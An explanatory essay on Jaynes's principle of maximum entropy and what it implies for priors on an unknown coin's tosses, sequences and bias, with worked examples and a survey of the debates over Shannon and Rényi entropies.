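# Maximum entropy and the unknown coin: what the principle says about priors for a binary outcome

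## What is the principle of maximum entropy?

The principle of maximum entropy is a rule for turning incomplete information into probabilities. When the known facts about an uncertain quantity are too few to fix its probabilities, the rule selects, from all the probability distributions that agree with those facts, the one with the greatest entropy, a numerical measure of uncertainty. The American physicist Edwin T. Jaynes put the rule forward in 1957, at first to rebuild statistical mechanics (the physics of systems with very many particles) and later as a general method for statistics. Even for a coin about which nobody knows anything, the resulting probabilities depend on whether the uncertainty concerns the next toss, the whole run of tosses or the coin's bias.

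### Probability as a state of knowledge

For Jaynes, a probability describes what a person knows, so even a single case that will never recur can have one. Many textbooks instead define a probability as a frequency, so that the probability of heads is 0.5 if heads come up in half of a long series of tosses. Jaynes (1990) wrote in *Probability Theory as Logic* that probabilities express logical inferences about individual cases and need not match any physical tendency in the thing itself. If one of two people has peeked at a covered coin, they can give heads different probabilities and both be right.

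Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, argued that probabilities of this kind are not arbitrary, because consistency requires assigning the same probabilities in two problems where the information is the same. They are subjective in that they describe knowledge rather than something an experiment could measure, but objective in that they don't depend on the user's personality. He contrasted this view with the "personalistic" school of the statistician L. J. Savage, which allows two reasonable people with the same information to start from different probabilities. The consistency requirement is of little use without a procedure for getting from the information to the probabilities, and the principle of maximum entropy was Jaynes's main candidate.

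The probabilities a reasoner assigns before taking the data in hand into account are the prior. The probabilities after the data have come in are the posterior. Bayes' theorem connects them. For a hypothesis A and data D,

P(A given D) = P(A) × P(D given A) / P(D).

Suppose a drawer holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone takes out a coin without looking, so the prior for each is 1/2, and the first toss lands heads. The fair coin had a 1/2 chance of landing heads and the two-headed coin was certain to, so the overall probability of heads was 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4. The posterior for the fair coin is therefore (1/2 × 1/2) / (3/4) = 1/3. If a second toss also lands heads, the same calculation with 1/3 as the prior gives 1/5. After ten heads in a row, the probability that the coin is fair is 1/1025. A single tail at any point would raise it to 1.

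Bayes' theorem determines how to get from a prior to a posterior, but not which prior to start with. Here we based the prior on the contents of the drawer, but for a coin picked up in the street we have no such information.

It is also not obvious what a prior for such a coin should be a prior over. The *outcome* is the result of one toss, either heads or tails. The *sequence* is the ordered results of n tosses. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences, so two tosses have 4 and ten have 1,024. The *bias*, written θ, is the unknown number between 0 and 1 that would be the probability of heads on every toss if one knew it. For the coin from the drawer, θ is either 0.5 or 1, while for a coin of unknown origin it could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The *predictive probability* of heads on the next toss is the average of θ, weighted by the probability of each value. For the coin from the drawer, it was 3/4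 before the first toss, and after one head it is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6.

Beliefs about the bias fix the probabilities of all the sequences, which in turn fix the probability of the next outcome, but the probability of the next outcome does not fix the other two. For example, the probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2 both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin taken blindly from a drawer that holds one two-headed and one two-tailed coin. If the fair coin is tossed twice, each of the four sequences has probability 1/4. If the coin from the drawer is tossed twice, both tosses land heads with probability 1/2 and both land tails with probability 1/2, so the mixed sequences are impossible. A probability of 1/2 for heads on the next toss therefore doesn't determine whether the first toss is any guide to the second.

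### Entropy

Entropy puts a number on the uncertainty in a distribution. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on, their entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in units called bits, where Σ means a sum over all the possibilities and an impossible case contributes nothing. One way to read the formula is to take −log₂ p as the surprise at seeing something that had probability p. A certainty carries no surprise, an even chance carries 1 bit, and an event of probability 0.1 carries 3.32 bits. Entropy is then the surprise one should expect on average.

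For a single toss the sum has only two terms. At p = 0.5 it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. At p = 0.3 it is 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.7 × 0.515 = 0.881 bits, and at p = 0.1 it is 0.1 × 3.322 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469 bits. A two-headed coin has zero entropy. Entropy changes slowly near p = 0.5 and quickly near 0 and 1. It falls by about 0.12 bits between p = 0.5 and p = 0.3, and by about 0.41 bits between p = 0.3 and p = 0.1.

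Entropy also grows with the number of possibilities. When n cases are equally probable, it equals log₂ n bits, so eight equally probable cases have 3 bits of entropy, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. Calculations often use natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The unit doesn't affect which distribution has the most entropy.

Entropy is a property of a distribution, not of a coin. For the next toss, the fair coin and the coin from the second drawer both have an entropy of 1 bit. For sequences of two tosses, the fair coin has 2 bits and the other has 1. For the bias, the fair coin has the lower entropy, with 0 bits compared with 1 for the other. Anyone who proposes to maximise entropy therefore has to say first which of these distributions they mean.

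### What counts as a constraint

Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy is to choose the prior with the greatest entropy among all those that agree with the available information. He described it as the distribution that "assumes the least" about the unknown quantity. If entropy is the right measure of uncertainty, which needs a separate argument, any other choice would be less uncertain than the information warrants.

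The information must be what Jaynes called testable, meaning that for any proposed distribution there is a procedure that determines unambiguously whether it fits. Such information is more commonly called a constraint. For example, the statement that a quantity is less than 6 is a constraint, because one can check whether a distribution puts any probability at 6 or above. The average value of some function of the quantity in earlier measurements is also a constraint. Jaynes considered Laplace's bet of 11,000 to 1 that his estimate of Saturn's mass was within one part in a hundred, which becomes a constraint once one knows exactly what Laplace meant.

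Jaynes also considered the statement that a quantity has at least a 90 percent probability of exceeding 10. He counted it as testable but thought it less clear how it could lead to a unique prior. For a finite list of cases, maximising entropy does give a unique prior. If all one knows about a die is that a six has at least a 90 percent probability, the maximum entropy distribution gives the six a probability of exactly 0.9 and each other face 0.02.

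Jaynes contrasted these with the information that "Jones was very pleased" at the suggestion that a quantity might be greater than 100. Anyone who respects Jones's judgment learns something from this, but the principle cannot use it because there is no way to check whether a proposed distribution agrees with Jones's pleasure. Jaynes left such information to methods that others might discover later.

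The restriction matters for coins because most of what people know about them is too vague to be a constraint. "The probability of heads is 0.7" is a constraint, and so is "the expected number of heads in ten tosses is seven". But people more often know that mints do not set out to make lopsided coins, or that a stranger proposing a bet may have a trick coin. Someone has to translate this knowledge into numbers before applying the principle, and the principle does not help with the translation.

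### The general solution

When the constraints are averages, the maximum-entropy distribution always has the same form. Let a quantity take one of the values x₁, …, xₙ with unknown probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Suppose we know the averages F₁, …, Fₘ of m functions f₁, …, fₘ of the quantity. The problem is to maximize −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ while keeping the sum of the probabilities equal to 1 and the average of each function equal to its known value.

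The standard tool is Lagrange's method of multipliers. It attaches an unknown number to each constraint, adds the constraints to the quantity one wants to maximise, and looks for the point where the total stops changing as any pᵢ varies. The total is

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ + α(Σᵢ pᵢ − 1) + Σₖ λₖ(Σᵢ pᵢ fₖ(xᵢ) − Fₖ).

Setting its derivative with respect to pᵢ equal to zero gives

−ln pᵢ − 1 + α + Σₖ λₖ fₖ(xᵢ) = 0,

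and solving for pᵢ gives an exponential:

pᵢ = (1/Z) exp{λ₁f₁(xᵢ) + … + λₘfₘ(xᵢ)}.

Here Z is the sum of the exponentials over all n values. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1, and physicists call it the partition function. The multipliers λₖ are the numbers that make the averages correct, found by solving Fₖ = ∂ ln Z/∂λₖ for every k.

A vanishing derivative shows only that p is a stationary point. Let q be any other distribution that meets the same constraints. By Gibbs's inequality, −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ is never greater than −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ, and the two are equal only if q and p are the same. Because q meets the constraints, substituting the exponential form of p into −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ gives ln Z − Σₖ λₖFₖ, which is the entropy of p. Every such q therefore has less entropy than p, so p is the unique maximum.

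Jaynes's best-known illustration of the principle is a die problem he posed in lectures at Brandeis University in 1962. Somebody has tossed a die many times and reports only that the average number of spots was 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next toss. Teachers still set it, as in the Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables*. Course slides from CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, put the number of tosses at 10,000 and point out that we can't set each probability equal to the observed frequency of the face, because nobody recorded the frequencies.

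The constraint involves only the number of spots, so the probability of face i is proportional to e^(λi). Each face is therefore r = e^λ times as probable as the one before it. The average is 3.5 when r = 1 and about 5.1 when r = 2, so an average of 4.5 requires an r between 1 and 2. A numerical search gives r ≈ 1.449, or λ ≈ 0.371. The table compares this distribution with two others that also average 4.5.

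| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 2.328 |
| Equal chances for 3 to 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.000 |
| Equal chances for 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.000 |

The distribution in the middle row rules out ones and twos, which the reported average does not justify. The maximum entropy distribution favors the high faces as much as the average requires and keeps every face possible. A fair die has an entropy of log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits, so learning the average has removed about a quarter of a bit of uncertainty.

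The example uses the reported average of past throws as the expected number of spots on the next throw. With 10,000 throws this hardly matters, because chance would move the average of such a die by only about 0.015. With ten throws, chance would move the average by about 0.5, and we would be claiming much more than we know if we treated 4.5 as exact.

The general solution also handles redundant information. If the reported average had been 3.5, λ would be zero and all six faces would get 1/6, just as if there had been no report. Jaynes pointed out that redundant information always drops out this way, so a user need not check beforehand whether the constraints overlap. If the information is contradictory, such as a report that an ordinary die averaged 7, there is no solution.

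In a 1968 physics example, Jaynes used the principle and then Bayes' theorem. An impurity atom occupies one of many sites along a crystal, and X-ray experiments have shown that it mildly prefers sites where cos(kx), a periodic function of position, is positive. The average of cos(kx) is 0.3. Maximizing entropy under this constraint gives a prior in which each site's probability is proportional to exp{0.63 cos(kx)}, so the most favoured site is about 3.5 times as probable as the least favoured. If a physicist then fires neutrons at the crystal and counts how many bounce back, Bayes' theorem turns the prior into a posterior. If the chance of reflection at a site is sin²(kx), the prior gives a probability of 0.48 that the first neutron is reflected, compared with 0.50 if all sites were equally probable. Had the average been 0.95, the probability would have been 0.09. The forecast moves further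 from 0.50 as the constraint gets stronger, as it should with a sensible prior.

### No constraints at all

If the only constraint is that the probabilities sum to 1, the exponent is empty, Z equals n, and every case gets probability 1/n. This is the principle of indifference, which says that cases should get the same probability if there is no reason to favour any of them. Laplace was relying on it as early as 1776. The physicist Segev BenZvi, in his lecture slides *The Principle of Maximum Entropy*, calls maximum entropy "just a formal statement" of indifference. That is right for the unconstrained case, but maximum entropy also handles problems that indifference cannot, such as the die that averages 4.5. That average is a reason to favour the high faces, and indifference has no way of measuring how strong a reason it is.

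For one toss of an unknown coin, the principles of indifference and maximum entropy both give a probability of 1/2 for heads, which few people would dispute. Both also depend on how one lists the possible cases. For two tosses, the probability of two heads is 1/4 if the four sequences are treated as equally likely, but 1/3 if the three possible numbers of heads are.

### Where the principle came from

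Gibbs maximised entropy in 1902, nearly half a century before the quantity had that name outside physics. He was looking for the right distribution over the possible states of a physical system with a fixed average energy. He chose the one with the smallest average log probability, which is also the one with the greatest entropy. It is an exponential of the kind derived above, with the energy in the exponent. According to Jaynes, Gibbs never clearly explained why one should minimise this function rather than any other. The procedure worked extremely well, but its justification was disputed for some sixty years.

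In 1948 Claude Shannon, working in communications engineering, wanted to measure how much information a source of messages produces. He derived the entropy formula from a few general requirements that did not involve physics. Jaynes came across this work in the Princeton library while he was a graduate student in statistical mechanics. According to Holmes's *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Jaynes considered it the most important work by any scientist since the Dirac equation. If entropy measured uncertainty in general, then Gibbs had been doing inference when he described what one can conclude about a system from its average energy alone.

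Rosenkrantz (1989) records in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics I (1957)* that Jaynes first wrote up the idea in 1951, in a private communication meant to persuade the physicist George Uhlenbeck. Jaynes's 1957 paper recast statistical mechanics as a form of statistical inference and proposed maximising entropy as a general principle for reasoning from partial information. His book, *Probability Theory*, was published in 2003, after his death. By then the manuscript had been online for years and had "achieved cult status", according to the review *Honesty in Inference* in American Scientist.

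In a 1968 paper, Jaynes proposed that statisticians use the principle of maximum entropy, which he had applied in physics, to choose priors. He was confident about discrete quantities, and thought the principle might completely solve the problem of priors for them. He was more guarded about continuous quantities, because their entropy depends on a reference density, called the base measure, that the principle does not supply. For a coin, the sequence of tosses is discrete but the bias is continuous, so a maximum entropy prior on the bias requires a choice of base measure.

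## Why maximise entropy and not something else?

Like entropy, the quantity 1 − Σ pᵢ² is zero for a certainty and greatest when all cases are equally probable, and it is easier to compute. For the die whose throws averaged 4.5, maximising it gives a probability of 0.024 for a one and 0.310 for a six, while maximising entropy gives 0.054 and 0.347. Both distributions have the right average. Gibbs gave no clear reason for preferring entropy, and later arguments for it differ a good deal in their assumptions.

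With a single toss, it makes no difference whether we maximise entropy or the alternative. If we know the average number of heads per toss, we already know the probability of heads, and if we know nothing, both quantities are largest when that probability is 1/2. With two or more tosses the choice can matter. Two tosses, for example, have four possible sequences, and two averages do not determine all four probabilities.

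### Shannon's conditions

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, looked for a measure H of how uncertain we are about an outcome when we know only the probabilities. He wanted H to change continuously with the probabilities, and to grow with the number of cases when all are equally probable. He also wanted the uncertainty of a choice made in stages to equal the uncertainty of the first stage plus that of each later stage weighted by the probability of reaching it.

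His example has three cases with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can first settle whether the first case holds, which is an even chance, and if it does not, choose between the other two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The condition then requires

H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3).

The factor is ½ because the second stage occurs only half the time. The entropy formula gives 1.459 bits on the left side and 1 + 0.459 bits on the right.

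The condition on stages does most of the work in the proof. Picking one of eight equally probable cases amounts to three successive choices between two, so H for eight cases must be three times H for two. Reasoning of this kind, together with the requirement that H grow with the number of cases, forces H for n equal cases to be proportional to log n. Unequal probabilities follow by grouping. Take six equally probable cases and sort them into groups of three, two and one. To find the right case one has to find the group, which has probability 1/2, 1/3 or 1/6, and then the case within the group, so

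log₂ 6 = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + ½ log₂ 3 + ⅓ log₂ 2.

Solving for H gives 2.585 − 0.792 − 0.333 ≈ 1.459 bits again. The same method works for any fractions, and continuity extends the result to irrational probabilities. Apart from the choice of unit, −Σ p log p is the only formula that meets all the conditions.

Anyone who doubts the formula therefore has to doubt one of the conditions, usually the one about stages. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi later proposed a family of entropies, (1/(1−q)) log Σ pᵢ^q, in which a positive number q sets how much weight the more probable cases get. As q approaches 1, the formula becomes Shannon's. For q = 2, the entropy of Shannon's three-case example is 1.363 bits when calculated directly but 1.424 bits when calculated in two stages. Rényi's measure is still a plausible measure of uncertainty, and it does add up for independent events, so two tosses of a fair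 coin have 2 bits.

Shannon wrote that his theorem was "in no way necessary for the present theory" and that the real justification of his definitions lay in their consequences. He also started from known probabilities, so he did not need to choose any. Jaynes's rule requires a further step, from "H measures uncertainty" to "adopt the probabilities with the greatest H". If we know only that heads has a probability of at least 0.6, maximum entropy gives 0.6, the lowest value allowed. Someone else might choose 0.8, the middle of the range, and nothing in Shannon's theorem shows that this is a mistake.

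### Counting the ways

Five throws of a die can produce 6⁵ = 7,776 sequences. Suppose we know only that the throws added up to 19. Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, compares some of the combinations with that total. The numbers 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1 can occur in 120 orders, but four fours and a three can occur in only 5. If all sequences are equally probable, the first combination is 24 times as probable as the second.

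In general, M trials can yield the first case m₁ times, the second m₂ times and so on in

W = M! / (m₁! m₂! …)

different orders. When M is large, Stirling's approximation, ln m! ≈ m ln m − m, turns (1/M) ln W into −Σ fᵢ ln fᵢ, where fᵢ = mᵢ/M is the frequency of case i. This is the entropy formula with frequencies in place of probabilities. Jaynes used the result in his 1968 paper to connect the two. For any given constraint, the maximum-entropy probabilities are numerically the same as the frequencies that can arise in the greatest number of ways. The maximum is also very sharp. If two sets of frequencies have entropies H and H′ in nats, the ratio between the numbers of ways grows roughly as exp{M(H − H′)}.

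In 1,000 tosses of a coin, the number of sequences with 500 heads is 5.4 × 10⁸ times the number with 600, from the binomial coefficients. Entropy gives nearly the same ratio. The entropy of an even split is 0.6931 nats and that of a 60–40 split is 0.6730. Multiplying the difference by 1,000 gives about 20.1, and the exponential of that is 5.6 × 10⁸. For 10,000 tosses, the ratio between 5,000 heads and 6,000 is about 10⁸⁷.

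The number of sequences with 500 heads is a guide to what will happen only if all sequences are equally probable. If the coin has probability 0.6 of landing heads, each sequence with 600 heads is 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, times as probable as each sequence with 500. Fewer sequences have 600 heads, but that result is still about 7.5 × 10⁸ times as probable as 500 heads. The coin from the drawer that holds one two-headed and one two-tailed coin will land heads 1,000 times or not at all, although each of these results can occur in only one way.

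Korbel describes the general case. When independent trials have unequal weights, the frequencies settle near the values that minimise the relative entropy, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/wᵢ), which measures how far the frequencies p depart from the weights w. When the trials influence one another, W may not have the form above, and the same counting then leads to entropy formulas other than Shannon's.

Jaynes asked whether the maximum-entropy distribution can be proved correct and answered "Clearly not", at least in the sense of deductive proof, because people with different information will arrive at different maximum-entropy distributions. He imagined a Mr A who knows the averages of two functions and a Mr B who also knows a third. Mr B's distribution has no more entropy than Mr A's, and unless the third average is what Mr A would have predicted, the experiment will contradict Mr A somewhere. It may contradict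 Mr B too, if there are constraints he doesn't know about.

Jaynes made a weaker claim. If the analysis includes every constraint operating in the experiment, the maximum-entropy distribution is overwhelmingly the most likely one to appear. If the results keep disagreeing with it, a constraint is missing, as he thought had happened to Gibbs. By 1900 physicists knew that Gibbs's method gave wrong heat capacities, and that real systems always had less entropy than it predicted. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, which was the beginning of quantum theory. Jaynes concluded that the principle is most useful when its predictions fail, because the failure shows that a constraint is missing.

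The weaker claim is hard to refute because one can always blame a failure on an unknown constraint. Jaynes replied that ordinary coin-tossing theory is in the same position. If we assume a bias of 0.5 and see 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, we conclude that the bias was wrong or the tosses were not independent, and we keep the binomial formula. The comparison is fair, but it gives no reason to weight the sequences equally. A successful prediction also doesn't show that we know all the constraints. A machine that makes a coin alternate between heads and tails will produce exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, so the maximum-entropy frequencies will be right even though each result determines the next.

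Graham Wallis suggested to Jaynes a version of the argument that needs no repeated trials. We divide the total probability into a large number N of equal pieces and throw them at random into boxes, one for each case, with every box equally likely. The fraction of pieces in each box is that case's probability in a candidate distribution. If the candidate breaks a constraint, we discard it and throw again. The most likely surviving candidate is the one with the greatest W, and as N grows it approaches the maximum-entropy distribution. With 1,000 pieces and a box each for heads and tails, the arithmetic is the same as for the 1,000 tosses, so an even split is 5.4 × 10⁸ times as likely as a 600–400 split in favour of heads.

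Wallis's argument also covers events that happen once, because the randomness belongs to an imaginary way of picking probabilities. But making the boxes equal applies the principle of indifference, and for two tosses the result still depends on whether the boxes stand for sequences or for numbers of heads. If the boxes differ in width, the procedure minimises relative entropy with the widths as weights. The argument doesn't tell us which boxes to use, but once we have settled on equal ones, it explains why a constraint should shift the probabilities in the exponential way derived earlier.

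### Consistency

In the 1968 paper Jaynes also guessed that no other formula could reproduce all the desirable properties of entropy, and that somebody could probably now prove it. John Shore and Rodney Johnson published such a proof in 1980. They put their conditions on the rule for choosing a distribution and not on a measure of uncertainty, so the proof, if it works, also closes the gap that Shannon's theorem leaves open. In the wording that later authors use, the conditions are these:

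1. The rule gives a single answer.
2. The order or naming of the cases makes no difference.
3. One may treat separate groups of cases group by group or all together. If we learn something about the relative chances of a five and a six, for example, the ratios among the other faces of the die stay as they were.
4. One may treat separate systems, with separate information about each, one at a time or as a single large system. A coin and a die would be an example.
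5. With no information, all cases are equally probable. Shore and Johnson left this condition implicit, and later writers added it to the list.

Shore and Johnson concluded that any rule meeting the conditions must always give the same answers as maximising Shannon's entropy. Uffink (1995), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, reviewed this proof and similar ones and found them "flawed, or rest[ing] on unreasonably strong assumptions". According to Uffink, the reasonable part of the conditions also allows rules that maximise a Rényi entropy.

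Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, gave a version of Shore and Johnson's proof that makes its questionable assumption easier to see. The first three conditions force the rule to maximise a sum Σ g(pᵢ), with the same function g for every case. The fourth forces g to be a power of pᵢ, and the fifth requires the exponent q to be positive. So the rule must maximise (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)) for some positive q. This is equivalent to maximising the Rényi entropy of order q, which is Shannon's entropy when q = 1. Shore and Johnson had ruled out every other q by assuming that if the information about two systems is independent, the systems must be independent in the final distribution. Jizba and Korbel call this assumption strong system independence, and point out that having no information about an interaction is not the same as having no correlation.

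Two tosses are enough to show the difference. Suppose we know only that each toss has probability 0.7 of landing heads. The table gives the distribution that each of three rules selects, with H for heads and T for tails.

| Entropy maximised | HH | HT | TH | TT | Heads on toss 2 after heads | Heads on toss 2 after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi, q = 1/2 | 0.504 | 0.196 | 0.196 | 0.104 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
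| Shannon (q = 1) | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Rényi, q = 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

All three rules give answers that agree with the information. Shannon's rule makes the two tosses independent. With q = 1/2 a head makes another head more likely, and with q = 2 it makes another head less likely, although we have no information about how the tosses are related. If we raise both probabilities of heads from 0.7 to 0.8, the rule with q = 2 gives two tails a probability of zero, which nothing in the information justifies.

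This seems to count against the Rényi rules, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Shannon's rule also fixes the relation between the tosses by setting their correlation to zero. The two sides disagree about whether zero correlation is itself an assumption. If we have no information at all, the dispute disappears, because the fifth condition gives each of the four sequences probability 1/4 whatever the value of q.

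The argument has continued since, mostly among physicists. As Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) recount in *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*, Steve Pressé and colleagues defended Shore and Johnson's result in 2013 against the generalised entropies associated with Constantino Tsallis. Tsallis answered in 2015 that the axioms do not suit wide classes of systems, and Pressé and colleagues replied the same year. Oikonomou and Bagci (2019), in *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data*, argued that Rényi entropy breaks the conditions about groups and systems, and so introduces biases the data do not warrant. Jizba and Korbel disputed this in *Comment on “Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data”* (2019).

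Several recent papers accept that Shore and Johnson needed the extra assumption. *q-Exponential Random Graphs* (2026), on models of networks, traces their error to it, and so do Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*. How to choose q remains open. Ferro and colleagues advise using Shannon's formula when the number of possible states grows exponentially with the size of the system, and considering others when strong correlations make that number grow faster or slower. For ordinary tosses the number of sequences doubles with every toss, so by this test Shannon's formula is the right one. For the coin from the drawer of two-headed and two-tailed coins, there are only two possible sequences, however many times we toss it. We therefore need to know which kind of coin we have before we can apply the test.

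*Learn your entropy from informative data* (2025) adds the axiom that nobody should be able to infer q from a completely uniform distribution. Of the families it examines, only the Rényi entropies satisfy it, and one can then estimate q from data. This makes q another unknown about the system under study, and this approach doesn't help someone who has no data yet.

Trésor and colleagues try to restore uniqueness. They start from the idea that a method of inference should give the same answer however the problem is formulated. Their example is estimating how many people are in each room of a building. Learning that there are seven people on the first floor and not five should not change our estimates for the other floors, and if we have information only about whole floors, it should not matter whether the building's plan shows the rooms. These requirements alone leave a broad class of rules.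 The paper narrows the class to relative entropy by also requiring that information about totals not interfere with information about proportions, and that information about averages not interfere with the distribution. The result covers continuous quantities as well as finite lists. But the last requirement is what excludes the Rényi rules, much as strong independence does in Shore and Johnson's proof, and someone willing to give up strong independence may not see why they should accept this requirement.

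The rival rules have had some success in physics. Jizba and Korbel cite measurements of the sideways momentum of particles from high-energy proton collisions, which fit best with q between 1.05 and 1.10. They attribute this to the effective temperature varying between collisions. A follower of Jaynes could accept that explanation, keep Shannon's entropy, and average over the unknown temperature. On that reading, the fit reflects missing information, as in Gibbs's case, and is little evidence about which entropy to maximise.

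### A game with a penalty

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, develop a different kind of justification, which they trace back at least to the Danish mathematician Flemming Topsøe in 1979. A forecaster must announce probabilities for an event. Once the result is known, the forecaster's penalty is the surprise of that result, −log₂ of the probability they gave it.

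For a single toss, announcing a probability of 0.5 for heads gives a penalty of 1 bit whether the coin lands heads or tails. Announcing 0.7 gives a penalty of 0.515 bits if the coin lands heads and 1.737 bits if it lands tails. If we know nothing about the coin, we cannot rule out that tails is certain, so the worst-case expected penalty for 0.7 is 1.737 bits. Any announcement other than 0.5 has a worst case above 1 bit, so the maximum-entropy probability, 0.5, has the smallest worst-case expected penalty.

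The game gives a reason for the answer that looked odd earlier, which was 0.6 when we knew only that heads has a probability of at least 0.6. If the forecaster announces 0.6, the expected penalty is at most 0.971 bits, which occurs when the true probability is also 0.6. If they announce 0.8, the expected penalty in that case is 1.122 bits. But if the true probability is 0.9, the expected penalty is 0.522 bits for announcing 0.8 and 0.795 bits for announcing 0.6. Maximum entropy gives the more cautious forecast, which need not be the more accurate one.

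When the constraints are averages, the general proof is short. The maximum-entropy distribution p\* is an exponential of the constrained functions, so −log p\* is a constant plus multiples of those functions. Its expected value is therefore the same for every distribution that meets the constraints, and equals the entropy of p\*. For a die that averages 4.5, for example, announcing the maximum-entropy probabilities gives an expected log loss of 2.33 bits per throw, even if the die shows only fours and fives in equal numbers. If p\* is the true distribution, Gibbs's inequality shows that any other announcement has an expected loss greater than the entropy of p\*, so its worst case must be higher.

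The result requires that a mixture of any two permitted distributions is also permitted. This can fail in quite ordinary cases, such as when we know that the probability of heads is either 0.3 or 0.9. Maximising entropy selects 0.3, but if the truth is 0.9, announcing 0.3 gives an average loss of 1.615 bits, while announcing 0.5 gives an average loss of 1 bit in either case. Maximising entropy therefore doesn't minimise the worst-case loss here.

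The logarithmic penalty is also a choice. Grünwald and Dawid consider it clearly appropriate for designing codes, where −log₂ p is the length of a code word, and for a form of gambling in which a player repeatedly reinvests their winnings. They show that other penalties lead to other entropies. Under the Brier score, which penalises squared errors, the entropy is 1 − Σ pᵢ², and maximising it is the same as maximising the Rényi entropy with q = 2. In the problem of two tosses with heads at 0.7, a forecaster who faces the Brier score should therefore announce the bottom row of the table. Its expected penalty is 0.670 whatever the relation between the tosses, whereas the independent forecast's can reach 0.692. Under the logarithmic penalty the independent forecast is better, with a worst case of 1.763 bits against 2.103 for the bottom row. Part of the disagreement over which entropy to maximise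 is therefore about how the probabilities will be used.

Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether anyone ought to maximise entropy, and they note that all worst-case reasoning has problems. Such reasoning prepares for an opponent who picks the least convenient truth, and a coin is not an opponent. Someone can also announce 0.6 to limit their losses without believing that 0.6 is the probability, so the argument justifies a forecast better than it justifies a belief.

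### Frequencies and parameters

Jaynes's counting argument requires a repeatable trial, and the bias of a particular coin is not the result of one, because tossing the coin again does not produce a new bias. If a workshop had made thousands of coins and we knew their average bias, we could count the ways the biases might be spread over the coins and so get a prior for a coin from that workshop. A coin from the street comes with no such population, so the argument applies only to the frequency of heads in a long run, and only if we have a reason to weight the possible sequences of tosses equally.

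Shannon's conditions, Wallis's pieces of probability and the consistency axioms apply to any finite list of possibilities, whether or not anything can be repeated, so they can apply to a parameter. If we knew only that a coin's bias is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, they would lead to a prior of 1/3 on each value, whatever the choice of q. They run into difficulty when the bias can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Wallis's boxes would then have to be intervals, and intervals of equal width in θ have unequal widths in θ². Jizba and Korbel note that continuous quantities require relative entropy, and the consistency axioms do not determine which base measure represents knowing nothing about a coin.

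The penalty game works only for things that somebody eventually observes. It can penalise a forecaster's probabilities for the next toss or for a whole sequence, but not a prior on the bias θ, because nobody ever observes θ. The game therefore applies to a prior on the bias only through the forecasts that follow from it.

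## What does the principle say about the tosses themselves?

The principle is easier to apply to the tosses than to the bias, because a finite list of possible results needs no base measure.

### One toss

If p is the probability of heads, the slope of the entropy of one toss is log₂((1−p)/p), which is positive below 1/2, zero at 1/2 and negative above it. With no constraint, entropy is therefore highest at p = 1/2.

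A constraint that fixes p leaves nothing to maximise. If the constraint allows a range, the principle gives the permitted value closest to 1/2, because entropy falls as p moves away from 1/2 in either direction. This is why "at least 0.6" gave 0.6 earlier, and "between 0.6 and 0.7" would give the same. "At least 0.3" gives 1/2, the same as with no constraint. If we know only that p is either 0.4 or 0.6, the two values have equal entropy, so the principle does not determine which to use.

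The answer 0.6 is harder to accept when the information is about the bias. Suppose a workshop makes only coins with a bias θ of at least 0.6. The predictive probability of heads is the average of θ, which can equal 0.6 only if all the probability is on 0.6. Someone who adopts 0.6 for the next toss must therefore believe that the bias is exactly 0.6, which goes beyond the information given. Spreading the probability evenly over biases from 0.6 to 1 would give 0.8. The entropy of a single toss depends only on the average of θ, so it does not reflect how uncertain we are about θ.

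### A sequence of tosses

With no constraint, the principle assigns probability 1/2ⁿ to each of the 2ⁿ possible sequences of n tosses. This uniform prior on sequences has n bits of entropy, the most that n tosses can have. Ten heads in a row, for example, has probability 1/1,024, the same as any other sequence of ten tosses.

Under this prior, no run of heads changes the forecast for the next toss. Suppose we plan N tosses and have seen the first n of them. Of all the sequences, 2^(N−n) begin with the results we have seen, and half of those continue with heads. Since all sequences are equally probable,

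P(heads next, given the results so far) = 2^(N−n−1) / 2^(N−n) = 1/2.

The calculation does not depend on the results. The probability of heads is still 1/2 after thirty heads in a row, after 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, or after a perfect alternation of heads and tails.

By Shannon's condition on choices made in stages, the entropy of a sequence of n tosses is the entropy of the first toss, plus the average entropy of the second once we know the first, and so on. Each term is at most 1 bit, so the total reaches its maximum of n bits only if every toss is an even chance, whatever the earlier results. Any prior that lets early tosses change the forecast for later ones therefore has less than the maximum entropy.

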